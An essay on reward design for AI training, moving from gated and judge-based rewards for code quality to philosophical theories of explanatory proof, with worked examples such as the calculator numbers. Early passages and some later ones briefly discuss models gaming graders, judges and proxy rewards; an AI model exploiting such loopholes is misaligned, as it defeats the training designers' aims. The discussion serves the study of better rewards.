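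The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing software issues wherever tests exist, with softer signals such as learned preferences to supplement them. One way to combine them is a *gated reward*, in which quality counts only if the output is correct. Lu and colleagues score patches similarly. A patch gets zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would insist on, and otherwise gets a weighted score for the rubric items it satisfies.

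They also test their rubrics. Each task's author writes a deliberately bad solution and tries to get it past the grader, then writes an unusual but valid one to check that the grader accepts it. An AI agent looks for further exploits. This is sensible for a benchmark, but training would give a model many more chances to find any remaining loopholes.

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses a model judge during training. The judge inspects the code, runs checks, and ranks the attempts that passed the tests, allowing ties where the evidence is unclear. The method then shifts advantage from the lower-ranked attempts to the higher-ranked ones. For example, with three passing attempts and one failure, it might change the passing attempts' advantages from +0.25 each to +0.40, +0.25 and +0.10. The failure stays at −0.75, so the ranking never helps an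 incorrect program.

Compared with a pass-or-fail reward, the method raised pass rates late in training, made training more stable, and used fewer turns and tokens. Rewarding quality did not reduce correctness, which is encouraging. But a model could make all these gains without writing code that is easier to maintain. There is also little published evidence on how models game judges of code quality during training, and this gap is concerning because models easily game other proxies.

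### A later change as the test

One advantage software has over proofs is that its requirements change, so someone eventually has to edit the program, and a verifier can check whether the edit worked. A proof of a fixed theorem is rarely tested this way because nobody has to change it once a checker accepts it, though proofs in a shared Lean library are a partial exception.

*CROCODIL* (2026), which studies how models edit code that other models wrote, uses a score of this kind:

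R = 0.2b + 0.4p_old + 0.4p_new.

Here b is 1 if the edited code builds and 0 if it does not, p_old is the pass rate on tests that the code already passed, and p_new is the pass rate on tests that it used to fail. This rewards the edit. To reward the original program instead, a developer could have a fixed editor model attempt the same change on every accepted program and average the scores. A gated version would be

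reward = C × (1 + λE),

where C is 1 if the original program is correct and 0 otherwise, E is the average edit score, and λ sets how much editability matters. Two correct programs would no longer tie. Suppose the change is to send warnings to a file. An editor that alters only `LOG_WARNING` would succeed on the maintainer's version and fail on Opus 4.8's.

The result depends heavily on which change is requested. If the request is to reword a warning, both versions do equally well, and if requests are predictable, a model could learn to pad its code with options for them. The result also depends on the editor, because a very strong one would notice the stray `std::cerr` lines and fix them, while a very weak one would fail on both versions. Hidden bugs in the original program would also lower the score, so a developer would need to separate failures caused by those bugs from failures caused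 by difficult edits. Otherwise, the reward would mostly measure correctness again.

Trial edits would also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra costs $3.87 per stage on Snorkel AI's leaderboard at extra-high effort. At that price, ten trial edits on each of four attempts would cost about $155 per training problem, though using a smaller model to make the edits would cost far less.

Perhaps the hardest choice is whether the code should be easy for people or for AI systems to work with. Snorkel AI also runs LibraryDesignBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Opus 5.5 leads it with a pass rate of 48.9%. METR thinks it possible but somewhat unlikely that documentation and formatting standards will matter less when AI systems do the maintenance. If that happens, a reward based on AI editors could favour code that models can change easily but people cannot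 follow.

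## Accounts that locate explanation in the proof

A developer can test a program by asking for a later change, but a proof of a fixed theorem rarely needs one, so a reward for explanation needs some other sign of quality. An obvious place to look is the proof itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces the idea of an explanatory proof back to Aristotle. Since the late 1970s, philosophers have proposed several features that might distinguish such proofs. If one of these proposals is right, a program might be able to detect explanation without consulting a reader.

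The calculator numbers are a convenient test case. Proof A divides each of the sixteen numbers by 37, and Proof B derives all sixteen results from the even spacing of the digits. A good theory of explanation should imply that Proof B is more explanatory, for a reason that also applies to other theorems.

### Varying the theorem

Mark Steiner, who began the modern debate in 1978, thought that an explanatory proof relies on a *characterizing property* of something the theorem mentions. *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (Weber and Verhoeven, 2002) restates his definition of this as a property that only one entity or structure in some family has. Steiner also set two tests. If we substitute another member of the family, the original theorem should fail. If we then use that member's characterizing property and keep the idea of the proof, we should get a new theorem about that member.

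Proof B passes both tests if the family consists of the bases in which people can write numbers. In base b, a calculator number is

ab⁵ + (a + d)b⁴ + (a + 2d)b³ + (a + 2d)b² + (a + d)b + a
= a(b⁵ + b⁴ + b³ + b² + b + 1) + d(b⁴ + 2b³ + 2b² + b)
= (b + 1)(b² + b + 1)[(b² − b + 1)a + bd].

In base 10 this is 11 × 111 × (91a + 10d), and 37 is a factor of 111. In base 12 the fixed factors are 13 and 157, so every calculator number is a multiple of 157. For example, 123321 read in base 12 is 295,945, which is 157 × 1,885 but not a multiple of 37. Changing the base also shows where the 37 comes from, which the base-10 version of Proof B does not. Proof A is much less helpful in base 12. Someone could check all sixteen numbers one by one, but nothing in the proof would suggest testing for divisibility by 157.

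The choice of family matters, and Steiner left "family" undefined. We could instead keep base 10 and vary the spacing of the digits. If the third digit is a + 3d rather than a + 2d, the same expansion gives 11(10101a + 1210d), which is still divisible by 11 but generally not by 37. Even spacing is therefore essential to the result, but 135531, which is not a calculator number, has it too. So it is unclear whether even spacing counts as a characterizing property.

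A program could run part of Steiner's test by replacing a constant in a Lean theorem with a variable and checking whether the proof still works. The tactic `ring`, which checks algebraic identities, can prove the factorization for a variable b. The tactic `decide`, which settles Proof A by computing sixteen answers, cannot do this because there are infinitely many bases. But the program would need to be given the constant to vary and the new theorem to prove. If the new theorem used base 12 and the number 157 instead of a variable, `decide` would also pass, and the test would not distinguish the two proofs.

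Some proofs that mathematicians call explanatory have nothing suitable to vary. Hafner and Mancosu give the best-known example in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* (2005). It concerns Kummer's test, a method for showing that an infinite sum of positive terms a₁ + a₂ + … has a finite total. Choose any sequence of positive numbers B₁, B₂, …. If the quantity

Bₙ × (aₙ / aₙ₊₁) − Bₙ₊₁

tends to a limit greater than 0, the total is finite. The puzzling part is that the B's can be anything.

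There is a short proof. From some point on, the quantity above is at least some fixed positive number r. Multiplying by aₙ₊₁ gives

Bₙaₙ − Bₙ₊₁aₙ₊₁ ≥ r × aₙ₊₁.

When we add these inequalities, the left side collapses to its first term minus its last. This never exceeds the first term, so the a's have a finite total. The mathematician Alfred Pringsheim thought this proof merely verified the test. His own, longer proof separates the sequences for which 1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + … has a finite total from those for which it does not. In the first case, Kummer's test is an ordinary comparison between two sums. In the second, he showed how to rewrite the condition as a comparison of the same kind. Pringsheim believed this gave the true reason why arbitrary B's work.

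Steiner cannot agree under his theory, because no property singles out an arbitrary sequence. A defender could point to the property "1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + … has a finite total or it does not", but every positive sequence has it, just as every whole number is even or odd. The defender could then say that the property characterizes the *set* of positive sequences. But Steiner had already rejected this kind of reply for proofs by induction, because a theorem about 1 + 2 + … + n does not mention the set of natural numbers. If he gave up that objection, induction would pass his other test too, since Hafner and Mancosu varied the induction principle to go up in steps of 2 and got a matching formula for the even numbers: 2 + 4 + … + e = e(e + 2)/4. Steiner would then have to accept as explanatory a proof he had used as an example of a non-explanatory one.

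This counterexample depends on Pringsheim's judgment, and many readers may find the short proof illuminating, since it shows that the B's cancel whatever they are. But the theory faces another problem. Michael Resnik and David Kushner pointed out that the standard proof of the intermediate value theorem, which looks explanatory if any proof does, fails when we replace the real numbers with the rationals.

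Weber and Verhoeven proposed a repair that treats pairs of proofs as explaining a contrast between two kinds of object. This works well for the calculator numbers, because the base-b algebra explains why base 10 gives 37 and base 12 gives 157. But the repair no longer explains what makes a single proof of a single theorem explanatory.

### Few patterns, many results

In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Philip Kitcher argued that science and mathematics explain by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few argument patterns as possible. An *argument pattern* is an outline with blanks and instructions for filling them in. The patterns must also be *stringent*, meaning that they tightly restrict which arguments fit them. Kitcher called the best such collection the *explanatory store*. On his account, a proof explains if it follows a pattern in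 the store, so whether it explains depends on more than the proof itself.

The pattern behind Proof B is to write the digits as letters, expand by place value and factor. The same pattern also shows that every six-digit palindrome is a multiple of 11, and that a two-digit number differs from its reversal by a multiple of 9. The pattern behind Proof A is to list the cases and check each one, which works for any claim about a finite list of numbers. So Kitcher's theory favours Proof B only if the store does not need the case-checking pattern. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, suspects that it does, because brute-force methods apply so widely that they would probably belong in it.

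*Beyond Unification* (Hafner and Mancosu, 2008) presses a similar objection using *real closed fields*, which are number systems that share the basic algebraic properties of the real numbers. Tarski found a procedure that can decide every statement about them that uses only arithmetic, inequalities, logic and variables for numbers. This one pattern covers every theorem of the theory, so by Kitcher's standard it should be highly explanatory. But rewriting x² − 4x + 5 as (x − 2)² + 1 shows why the expression is always positive, whereas Tarski's procedure puts the statement through the same mechanical steps as any other and returns "true".

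Mathematicians have objected to less extreme shortcuts. One method proves a statement for the real numbers, perhaps using properties that other real closed fields lack, and then uses a general theorem to transfer the result to all real closed fields. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* calls this a further problem for Kitcher, since mathematicians don't regard such proofs as explanatory. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel refused to use them in his book because he thought they explained the result only for the real numbers.

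A powerful automatic tactic in Lean resembles Tarski's procedure because it settles thousands of different goals with the same command. A reward for covering many theorems with few patterns would therefore encourage a model to use it everywhere. AI-written proofs already rely on automation more than Mathlib's do, and this reward would make that worse. Requiring stringency wouldn't obviously help, because a decision procedure fixes every step. Kitcher noticed that even a pattern that derives each claim from itself can be made stringent by allowing only claims that some genuine pattern already proves.

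His best reply is that he never meant to sort individual proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets his theory as an account of how to organize a whole body of knowledge, and some mathematical explanations seem to work at that scale. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, argues that philosophers have focused too narrowly on proofs, and that even Galois theory's explanation of which polynomial equations are solvable does not essentially depend on an explanatory proof. A reward based on this idea would have to score a proof by its effect on a whole library. There are far too many possible sets of patterns to search for the best one, and a proof's score would change whenever the library did.

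### What is striking about the theorem

Lange thinks we ask why a theorem holds because some feature of it strikes us, such as a symmetry, a surprising simplicity, or what he calls unity, where many separate cases turn out alike. On his account, a proof explains the theorem if it uses a feature of the same kind in the set-up of the problem.

The striking feature of the calculator numbers is that *all sixteen* are multiples of 37. Proof A only makes this more puzzling. Proof B traces it to the evenly spaced digits that the numbers share because they are calculator numbers. The published history of the problem fits this account. An article in *The Mathematical Gazette* asked whether the result was a coincidence, and the later article that supplied Proof B was titled "No Coincidence".

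An example from the mathematician Paul Zeitz shows how symmetry can play the same role. Suppose a machine picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, builds a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flips it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, and so is the chance of any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. One can prove this by writing the chance as an integral and integrating by parts repeatedly until almost everything cancels, but Zeitz thought that this calculation didn't really explain the answer.

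He preferred to have the machine generate 2,000 more random numbers, one for each flip, and count a flip as heads if its number is less than p, the first value. The number of heads is then the number of later values smaller than p. All 2,001 values come from the same source, so p is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. This proof derives the equal likelihood of every number of heads from the symmetry among the random numbers.

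Lange's theory also implies that some theorems have proofs but no explanation. The integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4, but nothing about this is striking, so there is nothing to explain beyond the calculation. The repetition of 1828 at the start of the decimal expansion of e, 2.718281828..., is striking, but no known proof traces it to a similar pattern in the definition of e, and mathematicians regard it as a coincidence.

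Viktor Blåsjö, a historian of mathematics, offers a counterexample in Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation*. The scalar product of two vectors has a coordinate formula, which in the plane is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, and a geometric one, the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Neither formula changes if we swap the vectors. The usual textbook proof that they agree uses the law of cosines and preserves this symmetry throughout, so Lange's theory favours it if symmetry is the striking feature. Blåsjö finds that proof unilluminating and prefers to project one vector onto the other, which breaks the symmetry but lets a student see where the coordinate formula comes from.

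Lange could answer that students are struck by something else, such as the appearance of a cosine in a formula about coordinates. The projection proof would then do well as an explanation, because projecting a vector involves a cosine from the start. This answer is reasonable, but it shows how easily one can choose the striking feature after deciding which proof explains. Lange admits that several of his notions are elastic. Kummer's test raises the same difficulty. The test's striking feature is that it works for every sequence of B's. The short proof treats all these sequences alike, while Pringsheim's divides them into two groups, so if Pringsheim was right about which proof explains, unity cannot be the reason.

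A program could check parts of the theory, such as whether swapping two variables leaves a statement unchanged and whether the proof survives the same swap. It could also count how many cases a proof treats separately. But a formal version of Proof B still has to apply the general formula to sixteen numbers, so the program would need to measure how much work each case takes. It could not determine from a Lean statement which feature mathematicians would find striking. Lange (2025), in *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics*, maintains that mathematicians generally agree about this in a given context. If so, a language model might learn to predict their answers, but the reward would then depend on the model's judgment as well as the structure of the proof.

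### Proofs by induction

A program could easily penalize particular proof methods, and induction is a natural candidate. A proof by induction shows that a claim holds for the number 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next, so it holds for every positive whole number. Students often complain that such proofs are convincing but don't help them understand why the claim is true.

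In an earlier paper, Lange gave a general argument that proofs by mathematical induction do not explain. A proof could also start at 5 and work both upwards and downwards. Lange argued that if ordinary induction explains, so does this version. The claim's truth for 1 would then help explain its truth for 5, and vice versa. Explanations shouldn't be circular, so neither proof explains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes objections to several steps of this argument. Alan Baker denied that the two versions explain equally well. Miguel Hoeltje, Benjamin Schnieder and Alex Steinberg rejected the assumption that a general fact explains its instances. Without that assumption, there is no circle. John Baldwin went further and argued that inductive proofs can explain.

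Lange's theory of striking features supports a milder conclusion. The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 6. An inductive proof checks 1 × 2 × 3 and then shows that if one such product is a multiple of 6, so is the next. A direct proof uses the fact that among any three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. The direct proof treats every triple alike, while the inductive proof treats the first one differently. Lange concludes that the inductive proof falls just short of explaining, which is much better than checking cases one by one. Penalizing all inductive proofs would therefore be too crude even on his view, and plainly wrong on Baldwin's.

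### What makes the theorem true

Other philosophers think that an explanatory proof identifies the facts that make its theorem true, which they call the theorem's *grounds*. For example, a ball is red and round because it is red and because it is round, so these two facts ground the combined one. On this view, a proof explains a theorem much as a cause explains an event.

Lange argued against this in *Ground and Explanation in Mathematics* (2019). One of his examples is that the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999 contain exactly 50,000 sevens. A counting proof tallies the sevens number by number. A padding proof adds 0 to the list and puts zeros in front of the shorter numbers, so that 7 becomes 00007. The list now contains all 100,000 five-digit strings, which have 500,000 digits in total. Each of the ten digits appears equally often, so there are 50,000 sevens. The counting proof seems to give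 the grounds, since the total depends on how many sevens each number contains, but the padding proof explains the result far better. By the same reasoning, Proof A gives the grounds of the calculator theorem but fails to explain it.

Maarefi (2025), in *Lange on Mathematical Explanation, Grounding, and the Divergence Thesis*, replied that Lange takes too narrow a view of grounds by looking for them among the logically simplest facts, such as the individual instances of a general claim. Maarefi thinks a fact can have several complete sets of grounds, some more informative than others. Both the counting proof and the padding proof might then be explanatory, but the padding proof much more so. For Maarefi, an explanatory proof traces the truth of a theorem back to the facts that determine it and answers the "why" questions along the way.

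Lange responded a few months later that treating the counting proof as an explanation, even a weak one, because it gives grounds assumes the point in dispute. He also denied that degrees of explanation solve the problem, since the padding proof explains more while giving much less information about the grounds and relying on zeros that have nothing to do with the original fact. On Lange's own theory, these zeros help because they show where the answer comes from: there are 100,000 strings of five digits, with ten possible digits, and 100,000 × 5/10 is 50,000.

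Lange seems to have the stronger argument here. Maarefi could still say that the even spacing of the digits determines that calculator numbers are multiples of 37, and this sounds right. But it is hard to see how to tell which facts determine a theorem without first deciding which proof explains it.

A program would face the same problem. It can list the earlier results that a Lean proof uses, but for Proof A the list would be sixteen correct and relevant divisions. Francesca Poggiolesi's proposal is more definite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, conceptual complexity increases from the assumptions to the theorem in an explanatory proof. A program could check this if someone ranked mathematical concepts by complexity, but producing that ranking would take most of the effort.

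### Better and worse explanations

Most of these theories try to sort proofs into those that explain and those that don't. A training reward instead has to rank several accepted proofs of the same theorem, and perhaps none of them is very clear. Wilhelm, in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, argues that philosophers should start with comparisons too. His basic relation, "at least as explanatory as", holds between proofs of one theorem from the same set of premises. This matches group relative policy optimization well, which also compares attempts at a single problem.

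Wilhelm suggests that the more explanatory proof better balances simplicity and *structural depth*. Simplicity depends on the number and length of a formal proof's lines and on how many non-logical symbols it uses. Depth is how much a proof's facts reveal about the mathematical structures involved. Wilhelm thinks Proof B is both deeper and simpler than Proof A. It uses the fact that calculator numbers have evenly spaced digits, which is deeper than the fact that 37 divides 123321, and it avoids Proof A's long list of calculations.

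The claim about simplicity is doubtful in practice, since Proof A can be a single command in Lean. Expanding both proofs into elementary logical steps might make Proof B shorter, but Wilhelm doesn't count the steps, and the count would depend on the logical system. Depth is a bigger problem because he explains it only through examples. A program that measured simplicity but not depth would just reward short proofs.

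Wilhelm holds that if we can delete lines from a proof and still have a proof of the same theorem, the shorter version is at least as explanatory. This part of the theory is easy to compute, because a program could remove steps and run Lean again. A reward based on this check would discourage the unused claims that a correctness reward lets through, but it could also discourage redundant steps that help a reader.

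A reward based on Wilhelm's theory would also have to specify which results a proof may assume. Suppose the theorem is already in the library and counts as a premise. Then any other proof of it can be cut down to a single line that cites the theorem, so the one-line proof is at least as explanatory as all the others. Wilhelm assumes that this one-line proof has no explanatory value, and it follows that no proof of the theorem has any. He accepts this for axioms, which he thinks have no explanation. But it would be odd for Proof B to have no explanatory value just because someone had added the calculator theorem to Mathlib.

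A reward based on Wilhelm's account would also have to turn comparisons into numbers. Wilhelm assigns each proof a degree of explanatoriness between 0 and 1, but requires only that the degrees respect the order. Suppose a group contains two accepted proofs, and each reward is 1 plus the proof's degree. Degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 produce advantages of +0.4 and −0.4, while degrees of 0.6 and 0.5 produce +0.05 and −0.05. The order is the same, but the training pressure is eight times as strong in the first case. Using ranks would remove the dependence on the size of the gaps. Wilhelm also leaves open whether every pair of proofs is comparable, so a sensible reward would allow for pairs that can't be ranked.

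Wilhelm doubts that Lange's theory could supply the comparisons instead, partly because two features seem either to be "of the same kind" or not, and partly because being striking is a property of the theorem and so is the same for all its proofs. Lange does allow for intermediate cases, such as induction. When the striking feature is unity, one could rank proofs by how many cases each treats alike, but this wouldn't help with symmetry or simplicity.

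### Whether proofs explain at all

Resnik and Kushner argued in 1987 that no proof is explanatory in itself. They held that people call a proof explanatory when it gives them what they want from it, which may be a particular strategy, extra information or an argument that is easy to follow.

Lange replies that wanting a proof does not make it an explanation. Someone might want to see all sixteen divisions, perhaps to check the claim, and still wonder why none leaves a remainder. This seems right and counts against the simplest version of the sceptical view. But a sceptic can answer that this person now wants a different kind of proof.

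Mathematicians' disagreements also give the sceptics some support. Euler proved that every whole number has as many partitions into odd parts as into unequal parts. The number 5, for example, has three partitions into odd parts (5, 3 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) and three into unequal parts (5, 4 + 1 and 3 + 2). Euler's proof manipulates infinite products until they match. James Sylvester's proof arranges dots in a diagram that can be read as a partition of either kind. Many specialists think that a simple pairing like Sylvester's gives the real reason, but Lange concedes that some may find the infinite products just as explanatory. The mathematician David Gale once denied any distinction between explanatory and non-explanatory proofs, though he later changed his mind.

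Even the sceptics' opponents think that a good deal depends on context. Lange accepts that extraterrestrials who noticed different features of a theorem ought to regard different proofs as explanatory. Wilhelm believes that comparisons between proofs are objective, but that how explanatory a proof must be to count as an explanation depends on context. The choice between Proof A and Proof B still isn't arbitrary, and almost everyone who discusses the example prefers Proof B. But a reward designer probably has to decide who the proof is for and what those readers want to understand.

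## Accounts that locate explanation in the reader

If it matters who a proof is for, a theory of explanation could start from readers instead of proofs. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, quotes Thurston's remarks on the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought that the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the result, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He saw something similar in newcomers to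 computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the printout.

Thurston's remark gives mathematics a goal, but a reward would also need an account of what understanding is.

### Explanation as whatever produces understanding

*Functional explanation in mathematics* (Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2019) defines explanation by its effect, using a definition from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. Roughly, someone explains a fact to an audience by deliberately producing a text, picture or other representation that, when properly taken in, improves the audience's understanding of the fact. An explanatory proof is then one that gives its readers understanding.

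Inglis and Mejía-Ramos support this with a story about the logician Solomon Feferman, who gave Mark Steiner a proof that seemed explanatory and challenged him to find its characterizing property, the feature that Steiner's theory requires. Steiner found one, but Feferman had judged the proof explanatory without seeing that property, so his judgment must have rested on something else. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos think that people in Feferman's position notice how much better they understand the theorem after reading the proof.

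On their account, people understand a subject better the closer they come to complete and fully connected knowledge of it. Psychologists call the structures that connect knowledge in memory *schemas*. A schema lets someone treat many pieces of information as one. To build or improve a schema, a reader uses three memory systems:

1. Sensory memory briefly holds what the reader sees or hears, and attention selects part of it.
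2. Working memory, where conscious thought happens, receives the selected part. It holds about seven items at most and loses them within 30 seconds unless the reader rehearses them. Words and images have separate channels, each with its own limit.
3. Long-term memory supplies schemas that the reader already has. The reader combines them with the new information in working memory and stores the reorganized result.

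The phone number 01123 581321 shows how much a schema can help. Its eleven digits overload working memory, but someone who recognizes the start of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, has only one thing to remember.

This model suggests why the features that Steiner, Lange and Kitcher proposed often accompany explanation. A characterizing property appears in both the theorem and the proof, so it is a cue that helps the reader retrieve the right schema. A striking feature, such as symmetry or unity, directs attention to the information that matters. Unifying several results merges schemas the reader had stored separately. The calculator-number example fits this model well because Proof A produces sixteen unconnected quotients, far too many to hold in mind, while Proof B needs one formula.

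None of these features defines explanation, though. A proof may lack all of them and still help readers in another way, perhaps with a diagram that lets them follow the argument through both words and images. A proof that uses a characterizing property may also fail to explain the result to readers unfamiliar with that property.

The model also implies that a proof's method alone does not determine whether it is explanatory. A common proof by contradiction that there are infinitely many primes requires the reader to reason about the largest prime, for which nobody has a useful schema. But a proof by contradiction can also show that 2 is the only even prime, since any larger even number is divisible by 2 and so cannot be prime. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos think this proof can explain because it connects two ideas that readers already have.

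They also propose an experiment in which mathematicians generate random numbers while reading a proof. The mathematicians should find the proof less explanatory, because the extra task would use up working memory. A theory based only on the text gives no reason to expect this, since the text would be the same.

### Learning a lot and understanding why

In *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, D'Alessandro and Lehet agree that mathematics explains by producing understanding, a view they call *noeticism*. But they deny that better schemas are what matters.

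Proof B is one of D'Alessandro and Lehet's counterexamples to the schema view. It fully explains why the calculator numbers are multiples of 37, but it uses simple algebra and leaves the reader knowing hardly anything else about them. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is the opposite case. It drew on a century of well-organized knowledge, yet the graph theorist Paul Seymour still wanted to know the "real" reason that four colours suffice. D'Alessandro and Lehet compare the schema view to the theory that owning a car just means being rich, which confuses two different things that often go together.

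On their own account, a proof explains when it meets an *explanatory objective*, a demand for a particular kind of insight. They sort objectives into four overlapping families: connecting different areas of mathematics, making a reason vivid and easy to grasp, identifying what a result depends on, and accounting for surprises. Readers often have no specific objective and are happy with any of these.

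Sometimes an objective becomes clear only after someone has met it. Euclid's lemma states that a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of its factors. This looks so basic that asking why it holds for whole numbers made sense only after algebraists found number systems where the corresponding statement fails for some numbers that cannot be factored further. The answer is that whole numbers factor into primes in only one way.

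D'Alessandro and Lehet seem right that a good explanation of a small fact need not teach the reader much. A reward for the total amount learned would favour a long proof full of side information over Proof B. They say Proof B succeeds because it intelligibly presents a reason for the shared factor, but whoever designs the reward would still have to make the difficult choice of what counts as a reason.

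### Why each step is there

Henri Poincaré observed in 1908 that a reader can check every step of a proof and still have no idea why the steps come in that order. Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, argue that such a reader has not reconstructed the proof's *plan*. They represent a plan as a tree whose root is the intention to prove the theorem. Each intention branches into more specific ones, down to single inferences. To understand the proof fully, the reader must identify this tree and be able to reach each decision in it by their own reasoning. The reader's degree of understanding depends on how much of the tree they can reconstruct.

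Their main example is James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem about *groups*. A group is a set with an operation like multiplication, an identity element 1, and an inverse for every element. Suppose a group has n elements and a prime p divides n. The theorem states that the number of solutions to xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. The proof is short:

- Consider all lists of p elements whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, because the first p − 1 elements can be anything and they determine the last.
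- Moving the first element of a list to the end gives another list whose product is 1. A list of p equal elements never changes, and each such list corresponds to a solution. All other lists fall into sets of p.
- If there are r solutions and s of these sets, then r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. Since p divides n, it must also divide r.

Each step is easy to check, but the steps don't show why anyone would think of these lists. McKay explained the idea briefly with the case p = 2. Every row of the group's multiplication table contains exactly one 1, so a group with an even number of elements has an even number of 1s. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so the 1s off the diagonal come in pairs. The number of 1s on the diagonal, which is the number of solutions to x² = 1, is therefore also even. McKay's lists extend this idea from pairs to p elements.

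Those introductory lines are logically unnecessary. In a Lean file they would be a comment, which the kernel ignores and a length penalty might remove.

In *Motivated proofs*, Morris (2020) applies a similar standard to individual steps. A proof is *motivated* if its readers can identify what each step is for and where it could reasonably have come from. For example, the identity 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² − k² is a complete proof that every odd number is a difference of two squares, but the two squares seem to come from nowhere. To find them, we can factor x² − y² as (x − y)(x + y) and write 2k + 1 as 1 × (2k + 1). Guessing that x − y = 1 and x + y = 2k + 1 gives x = k + 1 and y = k.

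Seeing the guess also leads to a new theorem, that every odd prime is a difference of two squares in exactly one way. The guess is the only option because a prime has no factors besides 1 and itself. By contrast, 15 is both 8² − 7² and 4² − 1².

Plans and motivation are difficult to use as measures of explanation because Proof A does very well on both. Its plan is to check sixteen cases, and none of its steps is puzzling. Hamami and Morris think a reader usually has to understand a proof before understanding why its theorem is true, and Morris thinks motivated proofs differ from explanatory ones in important ways. Rewarding plans and motivation might fix the unmotivated arguments that referees found in AI-written proofs, but it would not favour Proof B over Proof A.

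### What the reader already knows

*Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) builds the reader's knowledge into a formal definition of explanation. One way to explain why 4373 is the sum of two squares is to write it as 62² + 23². Fermat's two-squares theorem states that an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. Halpern suggests that a better explanation for someone who knows this theorem is that 4373 is prime and leaves a remainder of 1.

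Halpern describes an agent's beliefs by a set K of situations that the agent considers possible, each with a probability. Leaving out some technical detail, X explains φ to the agent if:

- making X true would make φ true in every situation in K;
- in any situation in K where X and φ both hold, at least one part of X belongs to a cause of φ;
- no smaller part of X meets these two conditions;
- X and φ both hold in at least one situation in K.

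The explanation is nontrivial if the agent could know φ without already knowing X. When there are several explanations, one of Halpern's criteria is to choose the most probable given φ.

Mathematical truths cause a problem here because they hold in every possible situation. The agent would already know them all, so none could be part of a nontrivial explanation. Halpern solves this by letting K include impossible situations, such as one where 4373 is not prime. This is sensible, since someone who has not checked may well think it isn't prime.

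The definition captures the idea that a good explanation supplies what the reader lacks and little else. For example, someone who has already noticed the remainder should only need to learn that 4373 is prime. But the definition would be very hard to use as a reward, because nobody can write down every situation that a human reader considers possible.

### Abilities that a test could measure

Avigad's approach is easier to test because he identifies understanding with abilities. If we ask a teacher what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis, the teacher will probably describe the problems the student can solve.

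Avigad gives two proofs that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. The first multiplies out

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²,

which is easy to check but leaves the result mysterious. The other uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1, and defines the *norm* of such a number as a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows immediately. Avigad reports that this proof gives even experts a warm feeling.

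It also lets readers prove more. If we replace i with a square root of −2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

Hamami and Morris reproduce a list of eleven abilities that Avigad associated with understanding a proof in 2008. Several of them would make good test questions, as the calculator numbers show:

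| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the idea | Why are all sixteen numbers multiples of 37? | Their digits are evenly spaced, which makes each number a multiple of 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37 |
| Fill a gap | Why is 111111a + 12210d equal to 1221(91a + 10d)? | 1221 × 91 = 111111 and 1221 × 10 = 12210 |
| Say where the proof uses a hypothesis | Where does even spacing matter? | In writing the third digit as a + 2d; the digits 1, 2 and 4 give 124421, which is not a multiple of 37 |
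| Transfer the method | What do all three-digit numbers with evenly spaced digits have in common? | They equal 111a + 12d, so they are multiples of 3 |
| Generalize | What if we read four evenly spaced digits forwards and then backwards? | The result is a multiple of 1111 but not always of 37; for example, 12344321 = 1111 × 11111 |

Someone who had read only Proof A could summarize it as "check them all" and fill in a missing division, but Proof A would not help them with the last three questions. A test that asks readers to go beyond the text can therefore distinguish the two proofs, even though both have plans that are easy to follow.

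Hamami and Morris classify filling gaps and generalizing as abilities connected with checking a proof rather than with understanding it. This is plausible for filling gaps but less so for generalizing, since someone could check every line of Proof B without considering the four-digit case.

### Which reader, and how to tell

Someone who thinks explanation lies in the proof could accept all this psychology and still hold that a characterizing property makes a proof explanatory, and that understanding is only the result. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos reply that a defender of this view must say why understanding gained from a characterizing property is special, when readers could gain the same understanding another way. The dispute may matter little for training, because a reward could measure readers' understanding in either case.

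A more practical problem is that a proof can explain a theorem to some readers and not to others. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos accept that a proof relying on a particular property does little for a novice who doesn't know the property, may help a reader who does, and adds nothing for an expert who already understands the whole proof. They think experts who call such a proof explanatory are imagining a reader it would help. D'Alessandro and Lehet find this implausible, because a proof can still be explanatory for someone who has mastered it.

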